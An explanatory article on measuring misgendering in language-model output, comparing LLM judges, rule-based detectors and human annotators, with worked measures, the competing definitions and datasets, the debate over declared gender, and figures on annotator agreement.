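# Why LLM judges and human annotators disagree about misgendering, and how to measure their agreement

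## Misgendering detection and the use of language models as judges

Misgendering means referring to a person with a pronoun, title, name or other gendered word that does not match that person's gender identity. Large language models (LLMs) sometimes do this when they summarise, rewrite or compose text. To measure how often, developers label each text in a sample of a model's output as misgendering or not, and report the share that is. Human annotators can label the texts, as can a program that matches words against lists, but many developers now use a second language model, known as an LLM judge. LLM judges and human annotators sometimes label the same text differently, so the reported rate can depend on which one labelled the sample.

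### Pronoun sets and gender profiles

English pronouns change form with their place in the sentence, so a person's pronouns make up a set.

| Subject | Object | Possessive (before a noun) | Possessive (alone) | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | her | her | hers | herself |
| they | them | their | theirs | themselves or themself |
| xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |

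Singular *they* refers to one person, as in "Sam left their coat". So does *xe*, as in "Xe rang, so I gave xem xyr keys". *Xe* is a neopronoun, a third-person pronoun other than *he*, *she* and *they*. Other neopronouns include *ae*, *ze* and *thon*. Language models recognise some pronouns more accurately than others. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports tests of 20 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, on 11 families of pronouns. Most large models recognised *he* and *she* with accuracy above 0.90. For *they*, the best models also passed 0.90, but mid-ranking ones scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Accuracy was lowest for neopronouns.

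A rater cannot tell from a name alone which pronouns are right for someone, so they need a gender profile, which lists the person's name, pronouns, accepted gendered terms and any deadname (a name that a transgender person was given at birth and no longer uses). For *MISGENDERMENDER*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) compiled profiles of 30 public figures from Wikidata and Wikipedia. They inferred the accepted terms from the pronouns, so a person who uses *she* takes feminine words such as "actress". Other tests use a source text instead of a profile. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 640 short English texts, and the pronouns in the original determined what the rewrite should contain. Neither dataset includes neopronouns, so neither can show how well a judge handles them.

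Some source texts don't specify a person's gender. A model that then writes *he* or *she* is gendering the person, that is, assigning a gender without evidence. Studies differ on whether to count this as misgendering.

### Why developers measure it

Detecting misgendering matters partly because misgendering harms the people concerned. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) cites health research that links continual misgendering to depression, dysphoria and suicidality. Hossain and colleagues surveyed 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States, too few to generalise from. About a quarter had encountered misgendering in AI-generated content, and more than three-quarters wanted software to detect it automatically.

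Misgendering is also a factual error, and it occurs in everyday tasks people give AI assistants. Kotek writes in a blog post about *ProText* that someone who asks for a more formal version of an email expects the people in it to stay the same people. The two models in that study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, misgendered in under 5 per cent of cases when the original text used *he* or *she*. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added *he* or *she*, usually in line with gender stereotypes.

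Developers also need to measure the rate of misgendering to tell whether a remedy works. Sitaram and colleagues wrote instructions on gendered language for each language, then had GPT-4o summarise invented meeting transcripts with and without them. Human raters found a wrong gender in 26 per cent of the summaries without the instructions and 14 per cent with them. Unfounded assumptions about gender fell from 70 to 24 per cent. The starting figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary summaries, because the prompt asked the model to specify every participant's gender, which encourages guessing.

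### Three kinds of rater

Human annotators read each text beside the profile and pick a label. Hossain and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test, and paid them $16 an hour. Three workers labelled each text as "misgendering", "no misgendering" or, if it was not about the target person, "irrelevant". Researchers derive a reference label from such votes, usually the majority choice, and score every other detector against it.

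A rule-based detector flags misgendering using word lists or pronoun matching. Hossain and colleagues built a naive version and a more careful one. The naive version flags any text that contains the deadname, or a pronoun or gendered noun that the person's profile excludes. The more careful version first groups the words that refer to the same person, then flags an excluded pronoun or noun only if it falls in the target person's group. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) examines an even simpler rule, which uses only the first pronoun a model produces. These rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can inspect them.

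An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the annotator's job. Zheng and colleagues introduced the general idea in 2023, according to *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges on cultural errors. A growing literature has since questioned the accuracy of LLM judges.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives instructions, a gender profile or source text, and the text to label. Hossain and colleagues gave their judges much the same instructions as their human workers. Under these instructions, any pronoun outside the person's listed set counts as misgendering, and so does a word like "man" or "Mrs." for a non-binary person. Wrong terms that refer only to the person's past do not count. The human workers' profiles included the person's gender identity, while the models' profiles included only names, pronouns and accepted terms.

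Prompts also differ in how much help they give the model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) distinguishes a bare instruction (zero-shot) from a prompt with worked examples (few-shot), a request for reasoning before the label (chain-of-thought), and a majority vote over several models and prompts (an ensemble). Hossain and colleagues combined worked examples with reasoning. Each prompt included five sample posts, each with a one-sentence explanation and a yes-or-no label.

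A judge outputs a label and often an explanation. Sitaram and colleagues required a justification in English before the verdict, and asked about wrong genders and unfounded assumptions in separate prompts. They still had to repeat the definition of a wrong gender in the prompt, because GPT-4o had counted assumptions as mistakes under earlier wordings. Some judges also mark a span, the exact words at fault. This makes a label easier to check, though *JuICE* cites a 2026 study by Kasner and colleagues in which models and people agreed only moderately on where the spans were.

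The judge in *ProText* instead reported which pronouns a rewrite used for the main person. It returned a category (masculine, feminine, neutral, mixed or none), a list of pairs such as "the doctor" with "his", and up to 50 words of reasoning. Comparing the category with the original text shows whether the rewrite changed the person's gender. The prompt told the judge to disregard nouns, including "woman" and "husband", so a rewrite that turned a social worker into a "nice lady" without using a pronoun would have passed.

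The main attractions of LLM judges are low cost and speed. Sitaram and colleagues had 20 transcripts per language and two summaries of each, and every summary needed three native speakers to read it. They could afford this for 27 of their 42 languages and dialects, which already meant 1,080 summaries and more than 3,000 readings. An LLM judge can label the summaries in the other languages for the price of the computing. It also needs no training of its own, whereas a classifier, the older alternative, has to learn from labelled examples in each language. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues turned to LLM judges for this reason in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*. The saving shrinks if people have to check the output. Kotek and colleagues checked all of their judge's labels by hand and advise others to do the same.

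### One text, three raters

Take an invented person, Robin Vale, who uses *they/them* and gender-neutral terms and whose deadname is Daniel. A model has written this summary:

> Robin showed Marcus the draft budget. He liked it, and thanked them for the extra work.

A human annotator sees that "he" refers to Marcus, who has just been shown the draft, and that "them" refers to Robin. The annotator therefore labels the text "no misgendering".

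The naive rule searches for words that Robin's profile excludes, so it finds the masculine "he" and flags the text. The more careful rule is right if its grouping program groups "he" with Marcus, and wrong if it groups "he" with Robin.

An LLM judge might return, "'He' refers to Marcus and 'them' refers to Robin, so no incorrect term refers to Robin. Label: no misgendering." It might instead read "he" as referring to Robin and return the opposite label with an equally fluent explanation.

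All the raters have the same words and the same profile. The right label depends on coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Resolving coreference means working out whom a pronoun refers to, which the story makes easy here. Other sentences are ambiguous, such as Kotek's example "The doctor called the nurse because she was late", where either person could be the late one. Suppose the doctor is the target person and uses *he/him*. The sentence misgenders him if "she" refers to the doctor, but not if it refers to the nurse. A reader who assumes that writers get pronouns right will choose the nurse, but the rater has to decide whether this writer did get them right.

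Human annotators and models both make mistakes about whom a gendered word refers to. Hossain and colleagues discarded their first round of human labels after finding such mistakes. In one case, workers marked a post as misgendering the actor Ezra Miller, who uses neutral terms, when its "she" referred to another user of the site. GPT-4 made the reverse error on a post that did call Miller "he", wrongly stating that no masculine or feminine word in it referred to Miller.

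*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on why models lose track of which pronoun belongs to whom. It studies a task in which a sentence gives a technician a pronoun and the model must later use the same one. In earlier tests cited in the paper, adding one sentence about a customer with a different pronoun cut accuracy by 34 per cent, while people made almost no errors. Trinley and colleagues traced the computation inside several open-weight models and found three competing processes. One retrieves the pronoun tied to the technician in the text, one repeats the most recent pronoun, and one falls back on the stereotype for the occupation. Together they accounted for at least 91 per cent of the models' choices. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and filling in a pronoun is a different task from judging one,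 so the finding is only a plausible explanation for errors by current judges.

### From labels to measures

If we change one word so that the summary says Marcus "thanked *her* for the extra work", it misgenders Robin. Flagging this version is a true positive, and leaving it unflagged is a false negative. For the original version, a flag is a false positive and no flag is a true negative. The naive rule flags both versions, so it scores one true positive and one false positive.

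Over a whole sample, the counts fill a two-by-two table. The numbers below are invented, for a judge that has labelled 200 summaries.

| | Reference label: misgendering | Reference label: no misgendering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the text** | 16 true positives | 12 false positives | 28 |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 4 false negatives | 168 true negatives | 172 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

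The usual measures all come from these four cells:

| Measure | Meaning | In this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all texts that misgender, by the reference labels | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of misgendering texts that the judge flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Specificity | share of texts without misgendering that the judge leaves unflagged | 168 / 180 = 93% |
| Precision | share of flagged texts that really misgender | 16 / 28 = 57% |
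| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 32 / 48 = 0.67 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). It is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it does not depend on the number of true negatives.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the judge. If half the texts in the sample contained misgendering, precision would rise from 57 to 92 per cent with the same sensitivity and specificity, because there would be fewer texts without it to flag by mistake. Precision figures from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless their prevalence is similar.

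Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is the most familiar measure but the most misleading one here. The judge above is 92 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 90 per cent accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, 81 of the 1,199 posts from X (6.8 per cent) contained misgendering. They tested Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, as a detector. Its toxicity score was 91.6 per cent accurate but caught only about two of the 81. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

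## What counts as misgendering

Precision, recall and the other measures are calculated as if the reference labels were correct, but those labels depend on how misgendering is defined. Researchers mostly share the general idea of misgendering, but they often measure something narrower, and they narrow it in different ways. The same sentence can therefore count as misgendering in one dataset and be acceptable in another.

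### Pronoun tests

The simplest rule compares the pronoun a model produces with one that the text has already given. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, applied it to sentences with a gap, a year before the same three researchers published *MISGENDERMENDER*. Each item states a person's pronouns, for example that Aamari uses *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself*, and then gives a sentence about Aamari with one pronoun missing. A program fills the gap with each of 11 pronouns in the right grammatical form and calculates the model's loss, a number that is low when the model rates the text as likely. The model's answer is the pronoun with the lowest loss:

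> answer = argmin L(*p*), over the 11 candidate pronouns *p*

Any answer outside the declared set of pronouns counts as misgendering. The templates cover five grammatical forms and 500 first names, and yield 3.8 million items. The models, which had at most about 7 billion parameters, answered correctly for 75.9 per cent of items with *he* or *she*, 34.2 per cent with *they* and 7.7 per cent with neopronouns. Newer models do better. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), an updated evaluation, keeps the format of starting from a declaration of pronouns.

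Two other datasets show the model a person's pronoun by using it in a sentence. In RUFF, which Gautam and colleagues published in 2024, one sentence refers to an accountant as "her" and the next has a gap for the same accountant's pronoun. TANGO, which Ovalle, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *I'm fully who I am* (2023), contains 2,880 openings for a model to continue freely, such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for…". The scoring program then compares the first pronoun in the continuation with the one in the opening.

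All three datasets therefore test only pronouns. Hossain and colleagues describe using the wrong pronoun as one type of misgendering, and add that pronouns do not indicate a person's gender identity. For example, a non-binary person may use *she* and a woman may use *xe*.

The format of the test also affects the result. Subramonian and colleagues converted each dataset to test six models both by ranking candidate pronouns and by reading what the models wrote. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2 per cent of items, and on the *MISGENDERED* items their agreement was close to chance. A judge labels written text, so a model's score from ranking pronouns is a poor guide to how much misgendering the judge should find.

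### Any word that conflicts with a profile

*MISGENDERMENDER* also counts nouns, titles and names. In a small pilot study, Hossain and colleagues labelled 160 posts on X about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman who uses *she*. They found misgendering in 39, none in 115, and could not decide on 6. Of the 39, 25 contained a wrong pronoun. The other 14 misgendered Jenner only through a noun or her deadname, so a test that checked only pronouns would have missed them. The posts are about one celebrity on one platform, and the proportions may be quite different in text written by a model.

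The wider definition is harder to write down. The four rules given to the human annotators list pronouns and gendered terms but not deadnames, although the profile includes them. The judge's prompt covers deadnames in a worked example that counts a deadname used in the present as misgendering.

The two sets of instructions also treat nouns differently. The annotators' rules tie nouns to pronouns, so masculine terms are wrong for a person who uses feminine pronouns. The judge's rules tie nouns to gender identity, so both masculine and feminine terms are wrong for a non-binary person. The two rules give the same result for most people, but not for a non-binary person who uses *she*. Calling her a "woman" is acceptable under the annotators' rules and misgendering under the judge's, so a human and a model could disagree about her even if both followed their instructions.

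### A change between source and output

*ProText* relies on a source text instead of a profile. Kotek and colleagues had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write the source texts. The writers introduced each text's main person by name (200 texts), occupation (180), title (130) or kinship term (130). The noun was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and the writer used *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun. One text calls a firefighter "she". The texts average 66 words, and many contain slang, sarcasm or typing errors.

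The policy allows a rewrite to keep the original pronouns, to use none, or to use gender-neutral ones. It forbids two changes:

- **Gendering:** the rewrite introduces a gendered pronoun that the source did not contain.
- **Misgendering:** the rewrite alters a gendered noun or pronoun so that it refers to a different gender.

The distinction matters because the two rates can differ widely. Kotek and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025 and found that both seldom misgendered people but often gendered them, calling nurses "she" and doctors "he". Counting only misgendering would make these models look nearly faultless. When the noun had no strong stereotype, as with "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". They did worst on titles and kinship terms and best on occupations. Kotek suggests the occupation result is better because occupations are common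 in existing bias tests, so developers have already worked on them.

The headline rates cover only the main person in each text. The models made other changes in 2.2 per cent of the data. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently because it treated anyone with a husband as a woman. It also turned a salesperson into a "salesman". Gemini treated *they* as plural in a text about a Mr. Jackson and wrote about "the Jacksons".

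The policy has gaps too. It forbids adding a gendered pronoun but does not mention adding a gendered noun, so, read literally, it counts "salesman" as neither gendering nor misgendering. Kotek and colleagues also use the terms inconsistently. In one example, the source text refers to Mrs. Thompson as "they" and GPT-4o's version uses "she". This is gendering under the policy, but they present it as misgendering. If *they* is Thompson's only pronoun, *MISGENDERMENDER* would count "Mrs." as misgendering as well, so the source text would already misgender Thompson.

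### Omission as misgendering

The broadest definition comes from legal scholarship. McNamarah (2021), in *Misgendering*, includes both using titles, pronouns and nouns that conflict with a person's gender and failing to use ones that match it. The failures include what McNamarah calls ungendering and unpronouning, in which a speaker uses gendered language for cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth) but withholds it from others. McNamarah gives the example of Danica Roem, the first openly transgender member of Virginia's legislature. After her election, a Republican leader proposed replacing "Gentleman" and "Gentlewoman" with "Delegate", apparently to avoid calling her a gentlewoman. McNamarah also counts deadnaming, because most names are gendered.

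The table applies the definitions to a few simple cases. The first four rows concern a transgender man who uses only *he*.

| Wording | Pronoun tests | *MISGENDERMENDER* | *ProText* | McNamarah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His name again, with no pronoun | Acceptable in free text, impossible in a gap test | Acceptable | Allowed | Misgendering if cisgender people get pronouns |
| *They* | Misgendering | Misgendering | Allowed | Misgendering if it serves to avoid *he* |
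| "Girl", with every pronoun correct | Not counted | Misgendering | Unclear | Misgendering |
| His deadname | Not counted | Misgendering, if about the present | Not covered | Misgendering |
| *He*, for a person whose gender the text leaves open | Not covered | Depends on the profile | Gendering | Depends on the person's gender |

### Hard cases

**Repeating the name.** Subramonian and colleagues labelled 2,400 model outputs by hand. They put texts without a pronoun in a separate category, then scored them as free of misgendering. That seems right for a single text, since people often repeat a name for clarity. But Llama-3.1 70B avoided pronouns particularly often for people who use *xe*, while it produced the other pronouns correctly. This resembles unpronouning, although McNamarah mostly has deliberate avoidance in mind. No rater could detect this pattern from one text, because it requires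 comparing the rate of missing pronouns across groups.

***They* for someone who uses *he* or *she*.** Kotek writes that the team "agonized" over allowing this, because it can be a microaggression (a small, often unintended slight) against transgender people. They allowed it because no one in their texts had a stated pronoun preference. But their results show why a blanket allowance is risky. Gemini replaced "he" or "his" with neutral language for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. Kotek and colleagues found such replacements only where the pronoun went against the job's stereotype or the job had none. Each replacement is within policy, but together they show that the models treat men in stereotypically female jobs differently.

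A model can use a person's correct pronouns but also a gendered noun that may misgender them. For example, some models wrote "Elizabeth is a girl" about an Elizabeth who uses *he/him*. Subramonian and colleagues recorded such nouns separately from pronoun errors and left open whether they count as misgendering, since for real people the answer depends on context. If a profile lists only pronouns, the rater has to guess, because a person's pronouns do not determine which nouns that person accepts. Listing the accepted nouns in the profile would settle the question.

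*MISGENDERED* excludes people who use more than one set of pronouns, while *MISGENDERMENDER* includes them and accepts any pronoun listed for them. The actor Elliot Page, for example, uses both *he* and *they*, and his profile allows masculine and neutral terms. But one of the annotators' rules forbids masculine or feminine terms for a person who uses neutral pronouns. Read literally, that rule would count "man" as misgendering Page, even though his profile allows masculine terms. A fixed list also cannot express preferences that depend on the setting. In the survey by Hossain and colleagues, respondents mentioned people who use neopronouns in LGBTQ+ spaces and *they* elsewhere.

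**The past.** *MISGENDERMENDER* makes an exception for the past, so it accepts a sentence in which the writer used to think of the rapper Lil Uzi Vert as a "he-man" but no longer does. The instructions do not define "past", which could mean the time before a transition or anything in the past tense. The second reading would excuse most biographies, and the dataset does not follow it consistently, since a generated sentence paired with Page's profile begins "She was born in 1846", stays in the past tense, and is labeled "misgendering". McNamarah defines deadnaming as using a birth name or previous name, with no exception for the past.

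**Quoting, asking and denying.** Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *MISGENDERMENDER* applies the label "no misgendering" to a post that quotes the claim "A woman named Ellen Page became a man named Elliot Page" in order to question it. It gives the same label to a post asking whether Buck Angel, a transgender man, should use the women's changing room. The second label is debatable, since the question might insinuate that he is a woman, but no word in it directly calls him one. Models also comment on pronouns unprompted. One wrote that a person named Ocie "is not a fan of being called a 'she'", which contains a wrong pronoun but respects Ocie's wishes.

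A text can also misgender someone without containing a wrong word. In one generated sentence, the writer disagreed with people who might think of the fashion model Andreja Pejić as a man. The sentence used her deadname, so Hossain and colleagues had GPT-4 and a rule-based editor correct it. GPT-4 changed only the name, and the human annotators accepted the result. The rule-based editor also changed "man" to "woman", so the writer now disagreed with people who might think of Pejić as a woman. The annotators labelled this version misgendering, although every word in it matched her profile. A definition based on forbidden words would miss this case, so the definition has to refer to what the text asserts.

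### The dispute over declared gender

All of these rules let a person's declared gender or pronouns decide which words are correct. McNamarah defends that principle by comparing misgendering to other historical forms of disrespect. White speakers have called Black men "boy", patients have called women doctors by their first names, and colleagues have refused to pronounce foreign names. In each case an ordinary word, or the lack of one, marks somebody as inferior. McNamarah uses the comparison to answer two objections. The first is that gendered language has traditionally followed the gender assigned at birth, so transgender people are asking for a special right. McNamarah replies that people generally expect others to respect the names and titles they choose, as women did when they asked for "Ms." The second is that pronouns are not slurs and so cannot be offensive. McNamarah replies that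 "boy" is not a slur in the dictionary sense either, but context makes it demeaning.

In *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (2016), the philosopher Stephanie Kapusta defines misgendering as the use of gender terms in ways that lower transgender people's self-respect, limit their means of defining their own gender, or cause them psychological harm. On this account, a philosopher's definition of "woman" can misgender people if it excludes some transgender women. The account explains why misgendering matters, but a rater could hardly apply it, because neither a text nor a profile shows whether a term had these effects.

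In *He/She/They/Ze*, Robin Dembroff and Daniel Wodak (2018) question the use of gendered pronouns. Their moderate claim is that people have a duty not to call genderqueer people *he* or *she*. Their radical claim is that people should not use gender-specific pronouns for anyone. If the radical claim is right, *ProText*'s allowance for *they* is justified, and even preserving a woman's *she* is somewhat questionable. Few measurement projects could adopt that standard, because it conflicts with what many people, including many transgender people, ask others to call them.

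Gender-critical writers reject the principle of declared gender. In *Material Girls* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Stock holds that "woman" and "man" refer to sex. She considers it a fiction to speak of transgender people as members of their declared gender, and thinks people may choose to take part in that fiction but should not have to. On this view, *he* is accurate for a transgender woman, and what is labeled "misgendering" is a breach of a contested convention. Some critics also object to compelled pronoun use, whatever the words mean. McNamarah cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh among those who suggest that requiring people to use particular pronouns may violate constitutional free speech protections. McNamarah answers that the rules target harassment, mainly at work, and do not force anyone to express an ideology.

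People disagree about whether words such as *she* and "woman" describe sex or gender, and about whether a speaker is obliged to use the words people ask for, whatever those words describe. Someone could hold that the words describe sex and still use the requested ones out of courtesy. Measurement can avoid both questions to some extent, because a rater can check a text against a profile without sharing the beliefs behind it, much as a copy-editor applies a house style. But the dispute returns when a developer calls the result an error rate or a measure of harm, because both descriptions assume that the profile is right.

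Public policy is divided as well. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it objects to, and cites as an example of bias a model that said one should not misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It does not define misgendering or prescribe pronouns, and it makes an exception for judgements that the user prompts or can readily see. That exception would probably cover a model that keeps the pronouns in a user's email, but it might not cover a developer's general rule about how to refer to transgender people.

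Whether a text misgenders someone is a separate question from what a company should do about it. In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, considered posts of two videos, one of a transgender woman being confronted in a women's toilet and one of a transgender girl winning a race. The Board recognised that the posts misgendered identifiable people, but a majority upheld Meta's decision to leave them up because they concerned a public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. A rater who thinks that a flag leads to removal may be reluctant to flag a borderline text, so it helps to tell raters what the label is for.

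### What a rater has to know

Differences in definition can look like mistakes. Suppose two raters read the Jenner posts without error, leaving out the six undecided ones. The first follows the full definition and flags 39 of the remaining 154. The second counts only pronouns and flags 25. They agree on 140 posts, or 91 per cent, but if the first rater's labels are the reference, the second rater's recall is only 64 per cent. A better model or a more careful annotator would not raise that figure, because the disagreement comes entirely from the definitions.

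Raters therefore need the same profile and the same answers to the hard cases before anyone compares their labels. For Robin Vale, the invented person who uses *they/them* and whose deadname is Daniel, the instructions might be:

> Label the text "misgendering" if the writer refers to Robin as *he*, *she* or any pronoun other than *they*, uses a masculine or feminine noun or title for Robin, or calls Robin "Daniel". Also use this label if the writer denies that Robin is non-binary. Apply the same rule to statements about Robin's past. Do not count words that the writer quotes or mentions without endorsing them. Repeating Robin's name is acceptable. If you cannot tell whether a word refers to Robin, choose "unclear".

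Other choices, such as exempting the time before a transition, are defensible as long as every rater makes the same ones. If Robin also used *she*, the instructions would have to state whether feminine nouns are acceptable too. A text about someone with no profile would need a separate label for gendering, since the rater cannot know whether the model guessed correctly. Unpronouning needs a different procedure, in which raters record whether each text uses a pronoun and an analyst compares the rates between groups.

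## How human annotators label misgendering, and how far they agree

Annotators given the same instructions can still label a text differently. Some have never come across *xe* or *fae*, some lose track of whom a pronoun refers to, and some are quicker than others to call a text offensive. Three studies of misgendering in English describe how they obtained human labels. The studies differ in who labelled the texts, what the annotators saw and which answers they could give.

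### TANGO: crowd workers who first learn the pronouns

Ovalle and colleagues collected human labels to check their first-pronoun rule. They drew 1,200 continuations at random from the output of versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT that were small even for 2023. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid about $12 an hour, read each continuation together with its opening and a table of six pronoun families: *he*, *she*, *they*, *ey*, *xe* and *fae*. They judged whether the continuation used the same family for the person as the opening did, answering "yes", "no" or, if the text had no pronoun, "N/A". They also scored the text from 1 to 5 for relevance and for coherence.

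Ovalle and colleagues did not expect the workers to know neopronouns, so they tested a group on a small batch of texts and then gave them a short lesson. One exercise asked which family *eirs* belongs to. Another asked whether "fae" is a pronoun in a sentence ending "about a fae", where it is a noun. According to the paper's main text, the error rate on neopronouns fell from 45 to 17 per cent, but the appendix describes the 45 per cent as the share of all errors that involved neopronouns. If the appendix is right, the two figures measure different things and the size of the improvement is unknown.

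Workers who had taken the lesson could go on to the full task. In all, 269 people took part, three for each text, and the majority answer became the reference label. Even if the 17 per cent is a true error rate, a majority vote removes many of the remaining errors. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that each worker is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

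> 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

This comes to 8 per cent when *e* is 0.17, but 43 per cent when *e* is 0.45, so without the lesson, voting would barely have reduced the error rate. The real gain from voting is probably smaller, because workers who don't recognise *fae* will tend to make the same mistake.

Ovalle and colleagues report one figure for agreement between workers, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They state that they used alpha for text quality, which means the relevance and coherence scores. They report no agreement figure for the pronoun labels, so the 0.53 does not show how far workers agreed about misgendering.

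### MISGENDERMENDER: crowd workers with a gender profile

Hossain and colleagues also used three Mechanical Turk workers per text, but selected them more strictly. Besides passing the qualification test, workers had to live in the United States and hold the "Masters" status that Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. Those who labelled model-written text also had to correct it, and took a further test on that task.

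Workers labelling a YouTube comment saw the video's title and description as well as the gender profile. They labelled biographies one sentence at a time, taking the earlier sentences into account. Hossain and colleagues describe no similar context for posts on X, where a reply may make little sense without the post it answers.

The instructions for the discarded first round came from the pilot study of posts about Caitlyn Jenner. After workers attached pronouns to the wrong people, the researchers rewrote the instructions, examples and tests, and told workers to check whom each pronoun refers to. The workers on TANGO needed different training because their main difficulty was recognising unfamiliar pronouns.

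Many of the model-written texts are deliberately hard to label. Hossain and colleagues prompted models to misspell a gendered word, to disagree with people who use the wrong one, or to ask a question and answer it. One result was "Is Jake Zyrus a woman? No, Jake Zyrus is not a woman." Zyrus is a transgender man, so the text respects his gender, but a hurried annotator might see "woman" and flag it as misgendering.

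The reported agreement on detecting misgendering is 87.4 per cent. Hossain and colleagues do not explain whether this is an average over pairs of workers or the share of texts on which all three workers agreed. Assuming at least two workers agreed on every text, a pairwise average of 87.4 per cent would mean that all three agreed on about 81 per cent of texts. If 87.4 per cent is instead the share of unanimous texts, the pairwise average is about 92 per cent. They also do not state how they turned three votes into one label, though presumably they used a majority vote.

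### Two experts

Subramonian and colleagues labelled their data themselves instead of using crowdworkers. Two of them, both experts on English pronouns, labelled 2,400 short passages that six models had written as continuations of items from *MISGENDERED* and RUFF. The sample had 50 passages for each combination of model, dataset and pronoun.

The two annotators developed their categories by labelling 200 other passages first. They settled on three:

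- **Correct:** the passage consistently uses the person's pronoun.
- **Misgendering:** the passage uses a wrong pronoun for the person anywhere, even if it also uses the right one.
- **No pronoun:** the passage refers to the person only by name or description.

One passage about Dennis, who uses *xe*, calls Dennis "xe" in one sentence and "he" in the next, so it counts as misgendering. A wrong grammatical form of the right pronoun, such as "to xe" instead of "to xem", still counts as correct. Annotators separately recorded any gendered words that the context did not call for, such as "sister" or "male".

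Both experts labelled the same 200 passages to measure their agreement. They chose the same pronoun category for 96 per cent of the passages (about eight disagreements) and agreed about the extra gendered words for 98 per cent (about four). With a sample of this size, the true rate of agreement on pronouns could plausibly be between 92 and 98 per cent. Apparently only one expert labelled each of the other 2,200 passages, so those labels had no second label to check them against.

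These were nearly ideal conditions. People who write guidelines together share an understanding of them that the written version may leave out, and crowd workers have only the written version to go on. The 96 per cent is therefore a level of agreement that two well-prepared annotators can reach, and other people following the same guidelines might agree less.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

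| | Ovalle and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Subramonian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texts** | 1,200 model continuations | 3,790 posts, comments and model-written texts | 2,400 model continuations |
| **Annotators per text** | 3 crowd workers | 3 qualified crowd workers | 1 expert, or 2 for the 200 shared texts |
| **What can misgender** | Pronouns | Pronouns, nouns, titles and names | Pronouns, with other gendered words marked separately |
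| **Labels** | Yes, no, N/A | Misgendering, no misgendering, irrelevant | Correct, misgendering, no pronoun |
| **Agreement on these labels** | Not reported | 87.4% | 96% |

Experts may agree with each other more than crowd workers do, but the last row can't establish this, because the texts and categories also differ. Crowd workers on *MISGENDERMENDER* had to interpret insults, jokes and questions about celebrities, while the experts mostly had to find the pronouns in a short passage and check whom they referred to.

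Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. Hossain and colleagues later asked crowd workers to assess automatic corrections of texts that misgender people. The workers agreed 96.3 per cent of the time on whether a correction had removed the misgendering, but 89.9 per cent of the time on whether it had made unnecessary changes.

Prevalence also affects agreement, because raters agree more often by chance when almost every text deserves the same label. Only 6.8 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' posts from X contained misgendering. If two raters each flagged that share of the posts at random, they would both flag 0.5 per cent of posts and both leave 86.9 per cent unflagged, so they would agree on about 87 per cent. Hossain and colleagues report 87.4 per cent agreement, though the close match is a coincidence.

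The workers' 87.4 per cent agreement covers all the sources together, and misgendering was more common in the YouTube comments (about 22 per cent) and the model-written texts (25.5 per cent) than in the posts from X. Random raters would agree on about 70 per cent of the whole dataset, so the workers did much better than chance overall. But for the posts from X alone, 87.4 per cent would be no better than chance, and Hossain and colleagues do not report agreement for each source. The experts' 98 per cent agreement on gendered words is also hard to interpret, because such words were rare in the passages based on RUFF and two annotators who never marked any would agree perfectly.

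A judge's 90 per cent agreement with the reference labels therefore does not show that it is better than Hossain and colleagues' workers or worse than Subramonian and colleagues' experts. Such comparisons are meaningful only if the judge and the people labelled the same texts using the same categories.

### What gender-diverse people want from a detector

None of the three studies selected annotators by gender identity or by the pronouns they use. Hossain and colleagues consulted gender-diverse people through their survey, but crowd workers supplied the labels.

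The 33 survey respondents were recruited through Queer in AI, the International Society of Non-binary Scientists and social media. Twenty-seven identified as non-binary and 7 as transgender women. Almost all (31) used *they*, 14 used *she*, 3 used neopronouns and 2 used *he*; some used more than one. The survey is therefore weak evidence about people who use *he* or neopronouns. Fourteen respondents had little familiarity with language technology, so the sample was not limited to specialists.

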